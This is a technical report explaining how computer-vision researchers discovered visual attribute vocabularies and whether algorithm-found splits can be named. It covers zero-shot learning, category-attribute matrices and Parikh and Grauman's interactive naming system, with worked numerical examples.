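# Nameability and the discovery of visual attribute vocabularies

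## What visual attributes are and why choosing them is hard

In computer vision, a visual attribute is a property such as "striped", "furry" or "metallic" that several classes of things can share and that a program can predict from an image. Grauman (2016), in *Attributes*, a lecture at the University of Texas at Austin, describes attributes as "human-understandable and machine-detectable". From about 2009 to 2016, many researchers built recognition systems around them. To identify an animal, such a system first worked out whether the image showed attributes such as stripes, hooves and a mane, then picked the animal that matched, instead of going straight from pixels to "zebra".

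Choosing the attributes was hard because algorithms could divide images in ways that separated the classes, but people who looked at the two groups could not always name the difference. A common summary of the period is that the most useful dimensions were often ones people could not name. Whether the experiments support this depends on how researchers defined "useful" and "nameable" in each one, and on how much accuracy a system lost when its builders kept only the named dimensions.

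Researchers disagreed about what "attribute" means. *Describing Objects by their Attributes* (Farhadi, Endres and colleagues, 2009) allows attributes to be "semantic or not". *Attributes as Semantic Units between Natural Language and Visual Recognition* (Rohrbach, 2016) requires an attribute to have both a visual and a textual form, and calls anything without a human-interpretable meaning a "feature". Under this narrower definition, an attribute cannot be unnameable. This report uses the broader definition because it makes the experiments easier to follow. A *candidate* is a division of the images that an algorithm proposes as an attribute before anyone has named it. The *attribute vocabulary* is the set of attributes that a system uses.

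### The two-stage recogniser

Object recognisers in the 2000s usually learned each class directly from image measurements. Farhadi and colleagues added attributes as an intermediate step. Their program measured colour, texture, edges and small local patches. Attribute classifiers turned these measurements into yes-or-no predictions ("has wheel", "is furry"), and a model of each category used those predictions as input.

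The middle layer was attractive because it was useful in itself. A recogniser trained only to name dogs and cats will mislabel a rabbit, but one that predicts attributes can at least describe it as white and furry. It can also identify what is unusual about a familiar object, such as a dog with spots or a bird whose head is out of view.

The bolder promise was recognition from a description alone. Most people who had never seen a zebra could pick one out after hearing that it is striped, black and white, and rather like a horse. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, gave machines a version of this ability, which researchers now call zero-shot learning. Their method, direct attribute prediction, starts from a table with a row for each class and a column for each attribute. The program trains one classifier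 per attribute on images of the known classes, taking the right answers from the table. To add a new class, somebody writes a new row. Given an image *x*, the program then scores each new class *z* by how well the predicted attributes match its row:

score(*z*) = ∏ₘ p(aₘ = aₘᶻ | *x*) / p(aₘ = aₘᶻ)

Here aₘᶻ is the table's entry for attribute *m* and class *z*, and the denominator corrects for how common each attribute is in general. Suppose the table has only two attributes, "striped" and "hoofed", each present in half the classes, and the classifiers give an image probabilities of 0.9 for "striped" and 0.8 for "hoofed". The denominator is then the same for every class and can be ignored. Zebra, which is striped and hoofed, scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Tiger, which is striped but not hoofed, scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The program therefore labels the image "zebra", even though it was trained without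 any images of zebras.

Where training images exist for every class, the second stage can be an ordinary classifier that learns from examples which combinations of attributes go with which class. The attributes then don't need names, since a nameless one can contribute as much to the classifier's accuracy as "striped" does. If the second stage is a table instead, the attributes need names, or at least someone has to understand each column well enough to fill in the row for a class that nobody has photographed.

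Having a name is not enough either, because a named attribute may not distinguish one category from another. Grauman's lecture describes a mule as furry, four-legged and tailed, but so are horses and donkeys. The lecture lists choosing the vocabulary as one of the field's open problems.

### Vectors, hyperplanes and confusion matrices

Every method in this literature first turns an image into a feature vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Each image is then a point in a space with one dimension per number, and similar images should be close together.

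Two hand-designed descriptors recur, Gist and the colour histogram. *Modeling the Shape of the Scene* (Oliva and Torralba, 2001) introduced Gist as a way to recognise a scene from its overall layout without first finding the objects in it. Standard Gist measures how strongly the image responds to edge-like filters at 8 orientations and 4 scales, then averages the responses within each cell of a 4 × 4 grid, which gives 8 × 4 × 16 = 512 numbers. A colour histogram is cruder. It counts the pixels in each of a set of colour bins and ignores their positions. The version in *Interactively Building a Discriminative Vocabulary of Nameable Attributes* (Parikh and Grauman, 2011) has 15 bins for each of three colour channels, so 45 numbers. The choice of descriptor limits which properties a classifier can detect. It can easily detect "green" from a colour histogram, or "open", said of a landscape, from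 Gist, which was designed with such properties in mind. Features from deep neural networks have since largely replaced both descriptors. *Zero-Shot Learning*, a 2017 comparison of methods, describes each image by 2,048 numbers taken from such a network.

The classifier was usually a linear support vector machine. It computes

f(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *b*

and answers yes if the result is positive and no if it is negative. The points where f(*x*) = 0 form a hyperplane: a line if the space has two dimensions, a flat sheet if it has three, and the equivalent flat boundary in 512. The vector *w* fixes which way the boundary faces and *b* fixes where it sits. When two groups of points are separable at all, many hyperplanes will separate them, and the support vector machine takes the one with the widest margin, the empty band between the boundary and the nearest points on either side. (If those nearest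 points have f(*x*) = ±1, the band is 2/‖*w*‖ wide.) A "soft-margin" version tolerates some points inside the band or on the wrong side, since real photographs rarely separate cleanly.

A *split* is a division of the images into two groups by such a boundary. Any choice of *w* and *b* gives a split, even if no word describes it. Whether people looking at the two sides would say "spotted" depends on the people as much as on the images.

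A confusion matrix shows where a recogniser goes wrong. It has a row for each true class and a column for each answer, and each cell holds the share of that row's images that received that answer. In the matrix on Oliva and Torralba's web page for their scene pictures, 79% of coast pictures are classified as coast, 12% as open country and 8% as highway, while 13% of open country pictures are classified as coast. A builder can use these errors to choose another attribute. One that differs between coasts and open country, such as water, would help more than one that picks out forests, because the program already classifies 91% of forest pictures correctly.

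### The datasets and where their words came from

Five collections of images supply most of the evidence.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals with Attributes | 30,475 | 50 animals | 85 |
| Outdoor Scene Recognition | about 2,600 | 8 kinds of outdoor scene | no fixed list |
| a-Pascal and a-Yahoo | 12,695 and 2,644 | 20 and 12 kinds of object | 64 |
| SUN Attribute | 14,340 | 717 kinds of scene | 102 |
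| Caltech-UCSD Birds | 11,788 | 200 bird species | 312 |

The vocabulary of Animals with Attributes is older than the dataset. Its table of animals and properties goes back to a 1991 cognitive science paper, according to the dataset's official page, ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009). The table has one value per class and attribute, so every photograph of a leopard counts as "spotted" even if the spots are in shadow. The original images could never be freely redistributed, and *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) introduced a replacement set of 37,322 images with the same 50 classes and 85 attributes.

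*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) took its list of bird attributes from an online tool for identifying species. The list has 28 groups of attributes, most of them about the colour, pattern or shape of one part of the bird. Belly colour, for example, has 15 options. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, marked the attributes in each image.

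Farhadi and colleagues chose the 64 attributes of a-Pascal themselves and had Mechanical Turk workers label each object. Two workers agreed on 84.1% of the labels, and two of the researchers agreed on 84.3%, so people who use the same name for an attribute can still disagree about whether an object has it. The classes in a-Yahoo resemble those in a-Pascal but combine the attributes differently; a-Yahoo has centaurs, for example, where a-Pascal has people and horses. Researchers can therefore use a-Yahoo to test whether a classifier has learned an attribute or something that usually occurs with it.

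The vocabularies of the two scene collections came from people comparing pictures. Oliva and Torralba had 17 observers divide 81 pictures into two groups, then split each group in two, and then split those again, explaining their criteria in a few words each time. The observers could not refer to objects or kinds of scene. At some stage, 83% of them used openness and 77% used naturalness. Patterson, Xu and colleagues (2014), in *The SUN Attribute Database*, adapted this into a task for online workers, who saw two small groups of scenes and listed what was present in one and absent from the other. With one scene in each group, the workers listed incidental details such as a treadmill or a yellow shirt. With many in each, they rarely found anything that one group shared and the other lacked. Two scenes per group worked, and more than 6,000 rounds, followed by some merging of synonyms and a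 few additions by hand, produced 102 attributes.

In both scene studies, people made or described the divisions, so the divisions were easy to name. When an algorithm makes them, they may not correspond to anything people have a name for.

### What each source of a vocabulary guarantees

Parikh and Grauman, whose system asked people to name splits that a machine had found, point out that attributes listed by experts are sure to have names, but may not separate the classes at hand or be detectable by a classifier in the chosen feature space. Patterson and colleagues note that the supply of possible attributes is effectively infinite, and give two examples that are easy to state but useless. Whether someone took the photograph on a Tuesday can't be determined from the image, and whether the scene contains air doesn't distinguish any scene in the collection from the others, because they all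 do.

Even when an attribute has a sensible name, its classifier can learn a different property. In a-Pascal, the labels for wheels and metal have a correlation of 0.71, so a classifier trained on "wheel" may respond to metal, and Farhadi and colleagues warn that it will then fail on a wooden carriage. Rohrbach notes that Animals with Attributes includes "smelly". A classifier for "smelly" may still help to tell animals apart, but only by detecting visible properties that correlate with smell.

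Attributes mined from text also come with names, and mining them costs less than hiring experts. But writers leave out what everyone can see. Parikh and Grauman doubt that a web search would reveal that highways and kitchens are both man-made, or that televisions and microwave ovens are both rectangular. Popular words may also describe a class well without distinguishing it from similar classes.

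An algorithm can instead search the feature space for boundaries that separate classes. The resulting splits are useful and detectable, at least on the training images, but they may not match any word because the search doesn't select for that.

Later work faced the same problem. *PACO* (2023), a dataset of the parts and attributes of common objects, dropped "shape" from its list because the differences in shape had no usable names. Current "language bottleneck" models, which classify an image through written concepts, still need a set of attributes. *Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space* (2025) distils one from freely generated descriptions of the classes.

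### Six animals

A small invented example shows that the properties a good attribute needs are distinct. A recogniser has to tell apart a leopard, a Dalmatian, a giraffe, a zebra, a polar bear and a gorilla, which form 15 pairs. An algorithm proposes two ways to split the animals, A and B, with equally wide margins. A person suggests the attribute "hoofed".

| Candidate | One side | Other side | Pairs separated | Word |
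|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split A | leopard, Dalmatian, giraffe | zebra, polar bear, gorilla | 9 of 15 | "spotted" |
| Split B | leopard, zebra, polar bear | Dalmatian, giraffe, gorilla | 9 of 15 | none |
| "Hoofed" | giraffe, zebra | leopard, Dalmatian, polar bear, gorilla | 8 of 15 | "hoofed" |

A candidate is *discriminative* if it helps to tell the classes of the task apart. Splits A and B are equally discriminative. A separates 9 pairs, and B separates 4 more that A leaves mixed, for a total of 13. A builder who discards B because there is no word for it loses those 4 pairs.

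"Hoofed" would make up the loss exactly, since adding it to "spotted" also separates four new pairs, and everybody knows what it means. But hooves are small and often hidden in grass, and neither Gist nor a colour histogram captures them well. A candidate is *predictable* if a classifier can compute it reliably from the image, with a wide margin, so that similar images get the same value. Splits A and B are predictable, but "hoofed" probably is not with these descriptors. The term is used in work on binary codes, which are strings of bits where each bit records which side of a learned split an image falls on. *Attribute discovery via predictable discriminative binary codes* (Rastegari, Farhadi and Forsyth, 2012) treated discrimination and predictability as two aims to balance.

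A candidate is *nameable* if people shown example images can say in a word or short phrase what varies. Split A is nameable, but split B is not. Real cases are similar. For example, Parikh and Grauman show a split with elephant, lion, polar bear and sheep on one side and gorilla, giraffe and giant panda on the other, for which their online workers found no good name.

Split B could fail this test for two reasons, though. People may be unable to see any difference, because the split may reflect only a regularity in 512 numbers. Or they may see the difference clearly but have no word for it, as Rohrbach says happens with faces and with the many patterns that are neither striped nor dotted. An experiment that only collects words will count both cases as unnameable.

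## Attributes defined as splits between classes

Two early systems used attributes that had no names. Farhadi, Endres, Hoiem and Forsyth defined theirs in 2009 by random comparisons between classes, and Yu, Cao, Feris, Smith and Chang computed theirs in 2013 by optimising a table of numbers. Neither group asked people to name the resulting attributes, so their experiments measure how useful the unnamed attributes were but not how many of them were unnameable.

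### Random comparisons

Farhadi and colleagues found that their 64 hand-listed attributes, which they called semantic, did not always distinguish one kind of object from another. A cat and a dog, for example, can have the same value for all 64. A simple probabilistic classifier (naive Bayes) identified only 74% of the objects even when it was given the true attribute labels, which is equivalent to detecting every attribute perfectly.

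They therefore added a second kind of attribute, called discriminative, which has the form "cats and dogs have it but sheep and horses don't". To make one, the program randomly picks one to five classes or attributes for each side of the split and ignores every object that belongs to neither side. It also picks a subset of the image measurements, such as texture or colour. A linear support vector machine then learns a boundary between the two sides. A classifier that splits cats from dogs by texture is trained without motorbikes, but it will still give every motorbike a value.

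The 20 classes of a-Pascal allow about 62 million such comparisons, not counting the choice of measurements. Farhadi and colleagues had the program learn tens of thousands of them and kept 1,000 that it could predict well on held-out validation images. They selected the splits for predictability and did not consider nameability. Each split was discriminative only in that it separated a few classes.

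Some of the 1,000 attributes may well have had names. Many people would call cats and dogs "pets" and sheep and horses "farm animals", although a classifier that uses only texture may have learned something else. An attribute can also be described by listing its classes, but the description covers only the classes listed. Knowing that cats and dogs have the attribute and sheep and horses don't is no help in deciding whether a centaur has it.

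### Choosing features for each attribute

For the hand-listed attributes, the researchers worried that a "wheel" classifier might learn "metal" instead if it could use all 9,751 of an object's "base features". These numbers recorded colours, textures, edges and local patterns over the whole object and in six parts of it.

The solution was to choose features within one class at a time. The program first looked for features that distinguished cars with visible wheels from cars without visible wheels. Both groups are metallic, so features that detect metal could not separate them. The program used logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which keeps only a few features by giving the rest a weight of zero. It repeated this for motorbikes, buses and trains, pooled the selected features, and trained one "wheel" classifier on all the classes using only those features.

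The classifiers were trained on a-Pascal and tested on a-Yahoo, where wheels and metal occur together much less often and their true labels have a correlation of only 0.17. With all the features, the classifiers' predictions for the two attributes had a correlation of 0.56 on a-Yahoo. With selected features, this fell to 0.28. Selecting features also raised the accuracy of recognizing new classes from a written description from 25.2% to 32.5%. The program could also report that an object had an attribute unusual for its class, and the share of these reports that were correct rose from 24.5% to 47.3%.

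This method can't correct a split between classes in the same way, because it needs examples of a class both with and without the attribute. In a split of cats from dogs, every cat is on the same side. If the cats in the training set are mostly indoors and the dogs mostly outdoors, nothing in the procedure prevents the classifier from learning to tell the backgrounds apart instead of the animals.

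### What the splits added to accuracy

Farhadi and colleagues then used the predicted attributes to name the objects in a-Pascal. More than 5,000 of the roughly 12,000 objects are people, so overall accuracy depends heavily on a single class. The mean over the classes gives each one equal weight. These are the results with a support vector machine as the final classifier:

| Input to the final classifier | Overall accuracy | Mean per class |
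|---|---|---|
| Base features | 58.5% | 35.5% |
| Hand-listed attributes, learned from all features | 54.6% | 28.4% |
| Hand-listed attributes and class splits, all features | 59.4% | 37.7% |
| Hand-listed attributes, learned from selected features | 56.1% | 34.3% |
| Hand-listed attributes and class splits, selected features | 58.3% | 38.1% |

Keeping only the hand-listed attributes lowers overall accuracy by 4.8 points and mean per-class accuracy by 9.3 points when the classifiers use all the features. With selected features, the losses shrink to 2.2 and 3.8 points. Much of the first gap therefore came from poorly trained classifiers for the named attributes rather than from missing attributes.

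The remaining gap is hard to interpret because one vocabulary has 64 attributes and the other has 1,064. Nobody tested whether adding a thousand hand-listed attributes would have helped as much as adding a thousand class splits, and labelling costs in 2009 made such a test unlikely.

With the support vector machine, using attributes gave an overall gain of less than a point over the base features. With logistic regression as the final classifier, the base features scored 54.6% and no set of attributes matched them. Farhadi and colleagues write that there is "little evidence" that their framework helps with ordinary naming.

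The class splits helped more when training examples were scarce. For this test the program used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the class of the most similar training example. With both kinds of attribute, the program did as well from about 40 examples per class as it did from almost 200 with base features. With the hand-listed attributes alone, it needed almost 100 examples per class to match the 32.5% it achieved from written descriptions. It needed 8 with base features and 3 with both kinds of attribute.

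Farhadi and colleagues also found that recognition using the unnamed class splits was about as accurate without the hand-listed, named attributes as with them. The named attributes were still needed to recognize a class from a description, because a person describing a goat cannot say which side of each of a thousand random splits it falls on.

### The category-attribute matrix

Random comparisons are an inefficient way to find a vocabulary, since each is chosen independently and many are redundant. In *Designing Category-Level Attributes for Discriminative Visual Recognition*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2013) computed the whole set of attributes together by optimisation. Their program needs only images with class labels and produces a category-attribute matrix, *A*, with a row for each class and a column for each attribute.

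The table has the same layout as the one Lampert and colleagues used for zero-shot learning, but people filled in the cells of that table, and every column had a name. Here the program fills in the cells with positive and negative numbers of different sizes, so each column is a graded grouping of the classes. For example, one column has high values for the mole and the Siamese cat and low values for the killer whale and the blue whale. The program then trains a classifier for each column. For an image *x*, these classifiers produce a list of numbers f(*x*), and the program chooses the class whose row is nearest to that list.

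Two quantities determine how well this works. The first, ε, is the average distance between f(*x*) and the row of the image's true class, so it is small when the classifiers can learn the columns. The second, ρ, is the distance between the two closest rows in the matrix. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2013), in *Additional Remarks on Designing Category-Level Attributes for Discriminative Visual Recognition*, prove that

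share of images misclassified ≤ 2ε / ρ

To prove this, suppose the program misclassifies an image. Then f(*x*) is further from the right row than from some wrong row. The two rows are at least ρ apart, so by the triangle inequality the distances from f(*x*) to them add up to at least ρ. The distance to the right row is the larger of the two, so it is more than ρ/2. Each mistake therefore adds more than ρ/2 to the total distance, which is *m*ε for *m* images, so there can be at most 2*m*ε/ρ mistakes.

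The bound applies to the images over which ε is measured, usually the training images, and is no guarantee for new ones. But it does suggest what a good matrix needs: rows that are far apart, and columns that a classifier can learn. Written as a formula, the aim is to maximise

Σᵢⱼ ‖Aᵢ − Aⱼ‖² − λ Σᵢⱼ Sᵢⱼ ‖Aᵢ − Aⱼ‖²

where Aᵢ is the row of class *i* and Sᵢⱼ measures how similar classes *i* and *j* look. Each column has a fixed length, since otherwise the program could improve the score just by making every number bigger.

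The first sum, category separability, rewards distance between rows. The second, learnability, penalises putting similar-looking classes far apart, because a classifier would then have to produce very different outputs for nearly identical images. The setting λ controls the balance between the two, and another setting, η, discourages columns that repeat earlier ones.

The two aims conflict over the classes that are hardest to tell apart. Yu and colleagues show, on a randomly generated similarity matrix for 50 classes, that a larger λ makes ρ smaller. The columns become easier to learn, but the closest rows move closer together. Neither sum depends on words.

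### A matrix of four animals

Four of the six animals from the earlier example are enough to show how the method works. Every entry here is +1 or −1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Class | Column A ("spotted") | Column B (no word) |
|---|---|---|
| Leopard | +1 | +1 |
| Dalmatian | +1 | −1 |
| Zebra | −1 | +1 |
| Gorilla | −1 | −1 |

The closest rows differ in one column, so ρ = 2. Suppose the classifiers give a photograph of a Dalmatian the values (0.6, −0.2). Its distance from the Dalmatian row is √(0.4² + 0.8²), or about 0.89, and its distance from the leopard row is about 1.26, so the program correctly answers "Dalmatian". If the second value were +0.2 instead, the two distances would swap and the program would wrongly answer "leopard". The distance from the Dalmatian row would then be about 1.26, which is more than ρ/2 = 1, as the proof requires for any mistake. If the average distance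 ε over all the images were 0.3, the program would misclassify at most 2 × 0.3 / 2 = 30% of them.

The objective also determines the order in which the program would choose the columns. Suppose the similarity is 0.9 for leopard and Dalmatian, 0.3 for leopard and zebra, and 0.1 for every other pair, with λ = 1. Any column with two animals on each side separates four of the six pairs. Each separated pair contributes (1 − (−1))² = 4, so every such column has a separability of 16 if each pair is counted once.

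The columns differ in their penalties. Column A separates the leopard from the zebra and three pairs that look less alike, for a penalty of 4 × (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 2.4 and a score of 13.6. Column B separates the leopard from the Dalmatian, so its penalty is 4 × (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 4.8 and its score is 11.2. The only other balanced column, with the leopard and gorilla against the Dalmatian and zebra, scores 10.4. The program would select A first and then B.

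In this example, the first column has a name because animals that look alike are on the same side, and people tend to have words for groups like that. The second column has no name, but the recogniser needs it. With column A alone, the leopard and the Dalmatian have the same row, so ρ is zero and the recogniser can't tell them apart.

### Results on animals, ImageNet and video

Yu and colleagues tested whether attributes designed on one set of classes would help a program learn others. They report that the designed attributes did better than the hand-listed ones on Animals with Attributes. They also report superior performance on ILSVRC2010, a set of 1.2 million ImageNet images. In a later doctoral thesis, *Scalable Machine Learning for Visual Data*, Yu describes the advantage as a higher recognition rate on new classes with few training examples.

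In the comparison on animals, the designed attributes had been optimised for almost exactly the task of separating these 50 animals in photographs. Nobody had chosen the 85 hand-listed attributes for that task, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of nameability. A fairer test of names would choose the best nameable attributes for the task, with the same number of columns and the same image features. Without that test, the result shows that a vocabulary fitted to the task beats one borrowed from elsewhere. This is useful to people building recognition systems, but it provides little evidence about language.

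Cost was another argument for the matrix. According to Yu's thesis, having people label a large set of attributes in detail is too expensive, whereas the design method uses existing class labels. Yu and colleagues applied the method to video. They designed 2,500 attributes from 518 categories at the ends of a hand-built taxonomy, then used the attributes to detect events in a standard collection of videos. Mean average precision, a score for how well a program ranks the right videos above the wrong ones, rose from 0.075 with low-level features to 0.123. Since the comparison was with low-level features, this result supports having an attribute layer but doesn't test whether its attributes should have names.

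### Recognising a new class without names for the columns

Nobody knows what values to enter in such a matrix for a new class, which is an obstacle to zero-shot learning. Yu and colleagues got around it by asking people about the classes instead.

Yu and colleagues took 40 animals from Animals with Attributes as known classes and 10 as new ones. For each new animal, ten users picked the five known animals that looked most like it. Each pick was recorded as 1 and everything else as 0, and the results were averaged over the users. A new animal's row can then be computed as an average of the known animals' rows, weighted by resemblance. In the four-animal example, suppose a cheetah's resemblance has a weight of 0.75 for the leopard and 0.25 for the Dalmatian. Its row would be 0.75 × (+1, +1) + 0.25 × (+1, −1) = (+1, +0.5), and the second number is usable even though nobody can say what it measures.

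This takes less work than describing the animals. Each user made 50 choices for the ten new animals, whereas filling in the 85 hand-listed attributes would take 850 entries. Yu and colleagues report that the method achieved the best zero-shot learning results to date on this dataset.

But this time people compared whole animals, and a judgement that a leopard looks like a bobcat covers shape, fur and posture at once. Such judgements could also fill in rows of named attributes, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out names. The method also needs known classes that resemble the new one. Someone who has only read that an animal has stripes and hooves can fill in a row of named attributes, but can't use that information directly in a matrix of unnamed ones.

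Another objection is that the program designs the columns for a particular set of classes, so they may change if a builder adds classes and runs the optimisation again. "Striped", by contrast, means the same thing however many animals are in the table. *Learning Discriminative Latent Attributes for Zero-Shot Classification*, a later paper on the same task, explains the transfer of knowledge from known to new classes by properties of this kind, such as "black" and "furry", which different animals share.

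### What the authors claimed about meaning

Yu and colleagues argued that their attributes could help to explain why the program had recognised an image as a certain class. One reason was that any attribute can be described by the classes with the highest and lowest values for it, as in "like a polar bear, unlike a walrus or a lion". The other was that the learnability term keeps similar classes together, which should favour groupings that people understand.

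Yu and colleagues give three columns as examples. They interpret the first as separating small land animals from ocean animals, and the second as separating black animals from those that are not black or only partly black. They suggest that the third roughly separates rodents from tigers and cloven-hoofed animals, but say it may have no concise interpretation. They write that "not all attributes designed can be semantically interpreted".

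Two out of three doesn't show how often such splits can be named, because the authors chose the examples and supplied the names themselves. They could also see the class names. Someone who sees "killer whale, blue whale" at one end of a list will quickly think of the ocean, even if the classifier mainly detects blue backgrounds. In a proper test of nameability, people would see only the images.

The technical report also proposes semantic projection, a way to get more meaningful columns. After computing a column, the program would replace it with the nearest one from a pool of named columns. The program could enlarge the pool by combining hand-listed attributes, as in "black or white" and "black and white", or by taking subsets of them, such as the kind of black found on chimpanzees. In one example, a person changed a few entries in a column so that it meant "water dwelling animals". The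 report leaves the automatic version for future work and doesn't measure its effect on accuracy.

The four-animal matrix suggests what could be lost by replacing a column with a named attribute. Suppose the pool contains "spotted", "striped" and "spotted or striped". The last two are the closest to column B, each differing from it on one animal. Whichever of them replaces B, the leopard and the Dalmatian then have identical rows, and ρ falls from 2 to 0. If the pool also contains "wild", then "wild, and spotted or striped" matches column B exactly, and no accuracy is lost. But wildness is not visible in an image, so that name would fit the table without describing what the classifier detects.

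*Modeling Attributes from Category-Attribute Proportions*, a later paper by the same research group with Yu again as lead author, describes attributes as properties that people can name. It also reduces labelling, but by learning from the proportion of each category that has an attribute instead of from a label on every image.

### Latent attributes beside named ones

Other researchers kept the named attributes and let a program learn more to go with them. The additions are usually called latent attributes, because no label in the training data specifies them. (Rastegari and colleagues' binary codes also consist of learned splits, but the program can put two images of the same class on different sides.)

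One reason to learn the two kinds together is that a fixed list may contain attributes that duplicate each other or that a classifier can't detect. *Improving Semantic Embedding Consistency by Metric Learning for Zero-Shot Classification* (2016) describes a method that jointly learns the attribute classifiers and each class's attribute values. The method turns redundant or undetectable attributes into discriminative ones and keeps the useful named attributes. An altered attribute may keep its old label in the table even though its meaning has changed.

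In papers from 2012 and 2014, Fu, Hospedales, Xiang and Gong developed a mixed vocabulary for home videos of social events such as weddings and parades, where a list of attributes was bound to be incomplete. *Attribute Learning for Image/Video Understanding* (Fu, 2015) presents the work in full. Its topic model represents each video as a mixture of recurring groups of features. Some groups correspond to user-defined attributes, and the rest can capture other regularities in the pictures and sound.

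Fu reports that the combined model improved recognition both from a few examples and from none, and that it was less affected by wrong attribute labels. Fu concludes that the program should learn the named and latent attributes jointly. If it learns the named ones first, their classifiers may pick up patterns that belong to something else, as the "wheel" classifier picked up on metal.

Some of the latent attributes were easy to describe. *Visualization of class-conditional data-driven attributes in consumer videos*, a page of examples from the 2014 paper, marks the points in each video that an attribute responds to. The examples include the bride and bridesmaid at a wedding, moving objects in a parade, and dancers on a stage. In other examples, latent attributes matched ones that users had already defined, so an attribute learned without a name can still correspond to an ordinary word.

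## How a 2011 system asked people to name machine-found splits

In 2011, Parikh and Grauman described a system in which an algorithm proposes splits and a person decides which to keep by naming them. It starts with photographs that have class labels but no attributes and produces a vocabulary in which every attribute has a name and a classifier. The program picks each candidate split to fix mistakes that the recogniser is currently making. Before showing a candidate to anyone, it estimates whether people could name it. Farhadi and colleagues had drawn their class splits at random and never asked people what the two sides looked like.

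Parikh and Grauman compare their desired vocabulary to the game of twenty questions. Three perfect yes-or-no questions could tell eight classes apart, provided the players understood the questions.

### One round of discovery

The recogniser has the usual two stages, and both use linear support vector machines. To add an attribute, the program goes through these steps:

1. Classify the training images with the current vocabulary and record how often the recogniser confuses each pair of classes.
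2. Find a group of classes that it confuses with one another.
3. Divide the images of those classes into two sets with the widest possible margin, ignoring the class labels.
4. Move each class entirely to the side where most of its images fell, and train a classifier to separate the two sides. Its boundary is the candidate.
5. Estimate the probability that people could name the candidate. If it is too low, discard the candidate and try another group.
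6. Show a person images from across the split and ask which property changes.
7. If the person names one, add the attribute to the vocabulary and retrain the second stage. Otherwise, try another group.

The loop stops when the vocabulary is large enough or the people have no more time. In the first round there is no vocabulary yet, and therefore no confusion to measure, so the program starts from all the classes. The search is greedy. In each round the program looks for a useful addition to the attributes already chosen, and it never removes an attribute that has become redundant.

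### Finding the confused classes

A confusion matrix can serve as a graph, with a node for every class and an edge between every two classes. The weight of the edge is the rate at which the recogniser confuses them. (The matrix has two numbers for each pair, since the recogniser may mistake coasts for highways more often than highways for coasts. The graph needs one, which could be the average.)

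The program divides this graph with normalized cuts, a method Shi and Malik developed in *Normalized Cuts and Image Segmentation* to divide a photograph into regions. In their graphs, the nodes are pixels and the weights measure similarity. In Parikh and Grauman's graph, a tightly connected group is a set of classes that the current attributes do not separate.

An obvious way to divide a graph in two is to cut the edges with the smallest total weight. Shi and Malik point out that this tends to break off single nodes, because a small group has few edges to cut. They therefore compare the weight of the cut with the total weight attached to each side:

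normalized cost = *c* / *a* + *c* / *b*

Here *c* is the total weight of the edges between the two groups. The value *a* is the sum of the edge weights at every node in the first group, and *b* is the same sum for the second group. An edge inside a group counts twice, once from each end.

In an invented example with four kinds of scene, the recogniser confuses coast and highway at a rate of 0.30, forest and mountain at 0.25, and every other pair at 0.03. The edge weights add up to 0.36 at both coast and highway (0.30 + 0.03 + 0.03), and to 0.31 at both forest and mountain (0.25 + 0.03 + 0.03).

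| Division | Weight cut | Normalized cost |
|---|---|---|
| Coast and highway / forest and mountain | 0.12 | 0.12/0.72 + 0.12/0.62 ≈ 0.36 |
| Coast / the other three | 0.36 | 0.36/0.36 + 0.36/0.98 ≈ 1.37 |
| Coast and forest / highway and mountain | 0.61 | 0.61/0.67 + 0.61/0.67 ≈ 1.82 |

The first division has the lowest normalized cut, so each confused pair stays together. It also cuts the least weight, so normalizing doesn't change the choice here.

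Normalizing matters when the recogniser already handles one class well. For example, a fifth class, tall buildings, might have a confusion rate of only 0.01 with each of the other four. Cutting off tall buildings alone then removes a weight of 0.04, against 0.14 for separating the two pairs, so the simple method would isolate the class that is already easy to recognise. The normalized value of that cut is 1.03, because the first fraction is always 1 for a single class. Separating the pairs gives a lower value, about 0.40, whichever pair the tall buildings join.

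Finding the minimum normalized cut is NP-complete, so Shi and Malik approximate it with an eigenvector calculation. The approximation is useful for a photograph with thousands of pixels, but eight classes can be divided into two groups in only 127 ways, and a computer could check them all.

In the four-class example, the program would start with coast and highway, the group with the higher average confusion. If it finds a split between them that somebody can name, the confusion between them should fall, and forest and mountain become the most confused pair in the next round. If the candidate split fails, coast and highway remain confused, and the program tries forest and mountain next. If every group fails, it tries random sets of classes.

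### From a group of classes to a candidate

The experiments used eight kinds of outdoor scene and eight animals, with 200 training images of each. Parikh and Grauman computed two descriptors for every image, Gist and a colour histogram, and compressed each to seven numbers by linear discriminant analysis. This technique finds combinations of measurements that differ a lot between classes and little within them, and eight classes allow at most seven such combinations. The compression makes the search easier but limits what it can find. For example, people can easily describe a day as sunny or cloudy, but if the weather varies in the same way within every class, the compression discards most of the information about it before the system produces any candidate splits.

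The choice of descriptor has a similar effect. Kovashka and Grauman (2015), in *Discovering Attribute Shades of Meaning with the Crowd*, object that such methods can only find patterns that the image features favour, even if people name the patterns afterwards. A descriptor of the whole image is also poorly suited to properties that occupy a small part of it. Parikh and Grauman's short companion paper, *Interactive Discovery of Task-Specific Nameable Attributes*, partly addresses this by dividing the faces of six male celebrities into horizontal blocks and searching each block separately. One of the resulting splits was "smiling". Duan, Parikh and colleagues later developed an interactive method for local attributes such as "white belly" in *Discovering Localized Attributes for Fine-grained Recognition*.

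Once the program has a group of confused classes, it uses max-margin clustering to divide their images. An ordinary support vector machine needs to know in advance which side each training image belongs on. Max-margin clustering chooses the sides and the boundary together:

minimise ‖*w*‖² + 2*C* Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and −ℓ ≤ Σᵢ yᵢ ≤ ℓ

Here yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the side of image *i*, and ξᵢ ≥ 0 measures how far the image intrudes into the margin or past it. *C* sets the penalty for intruding. The condition with ℓ keeps the two sides roughly equal in size. Without it, the program could put every image on the same side and make the margin infinitely wide. With 400 images and ℓ = 12, each side must have between 194 and 206 images.

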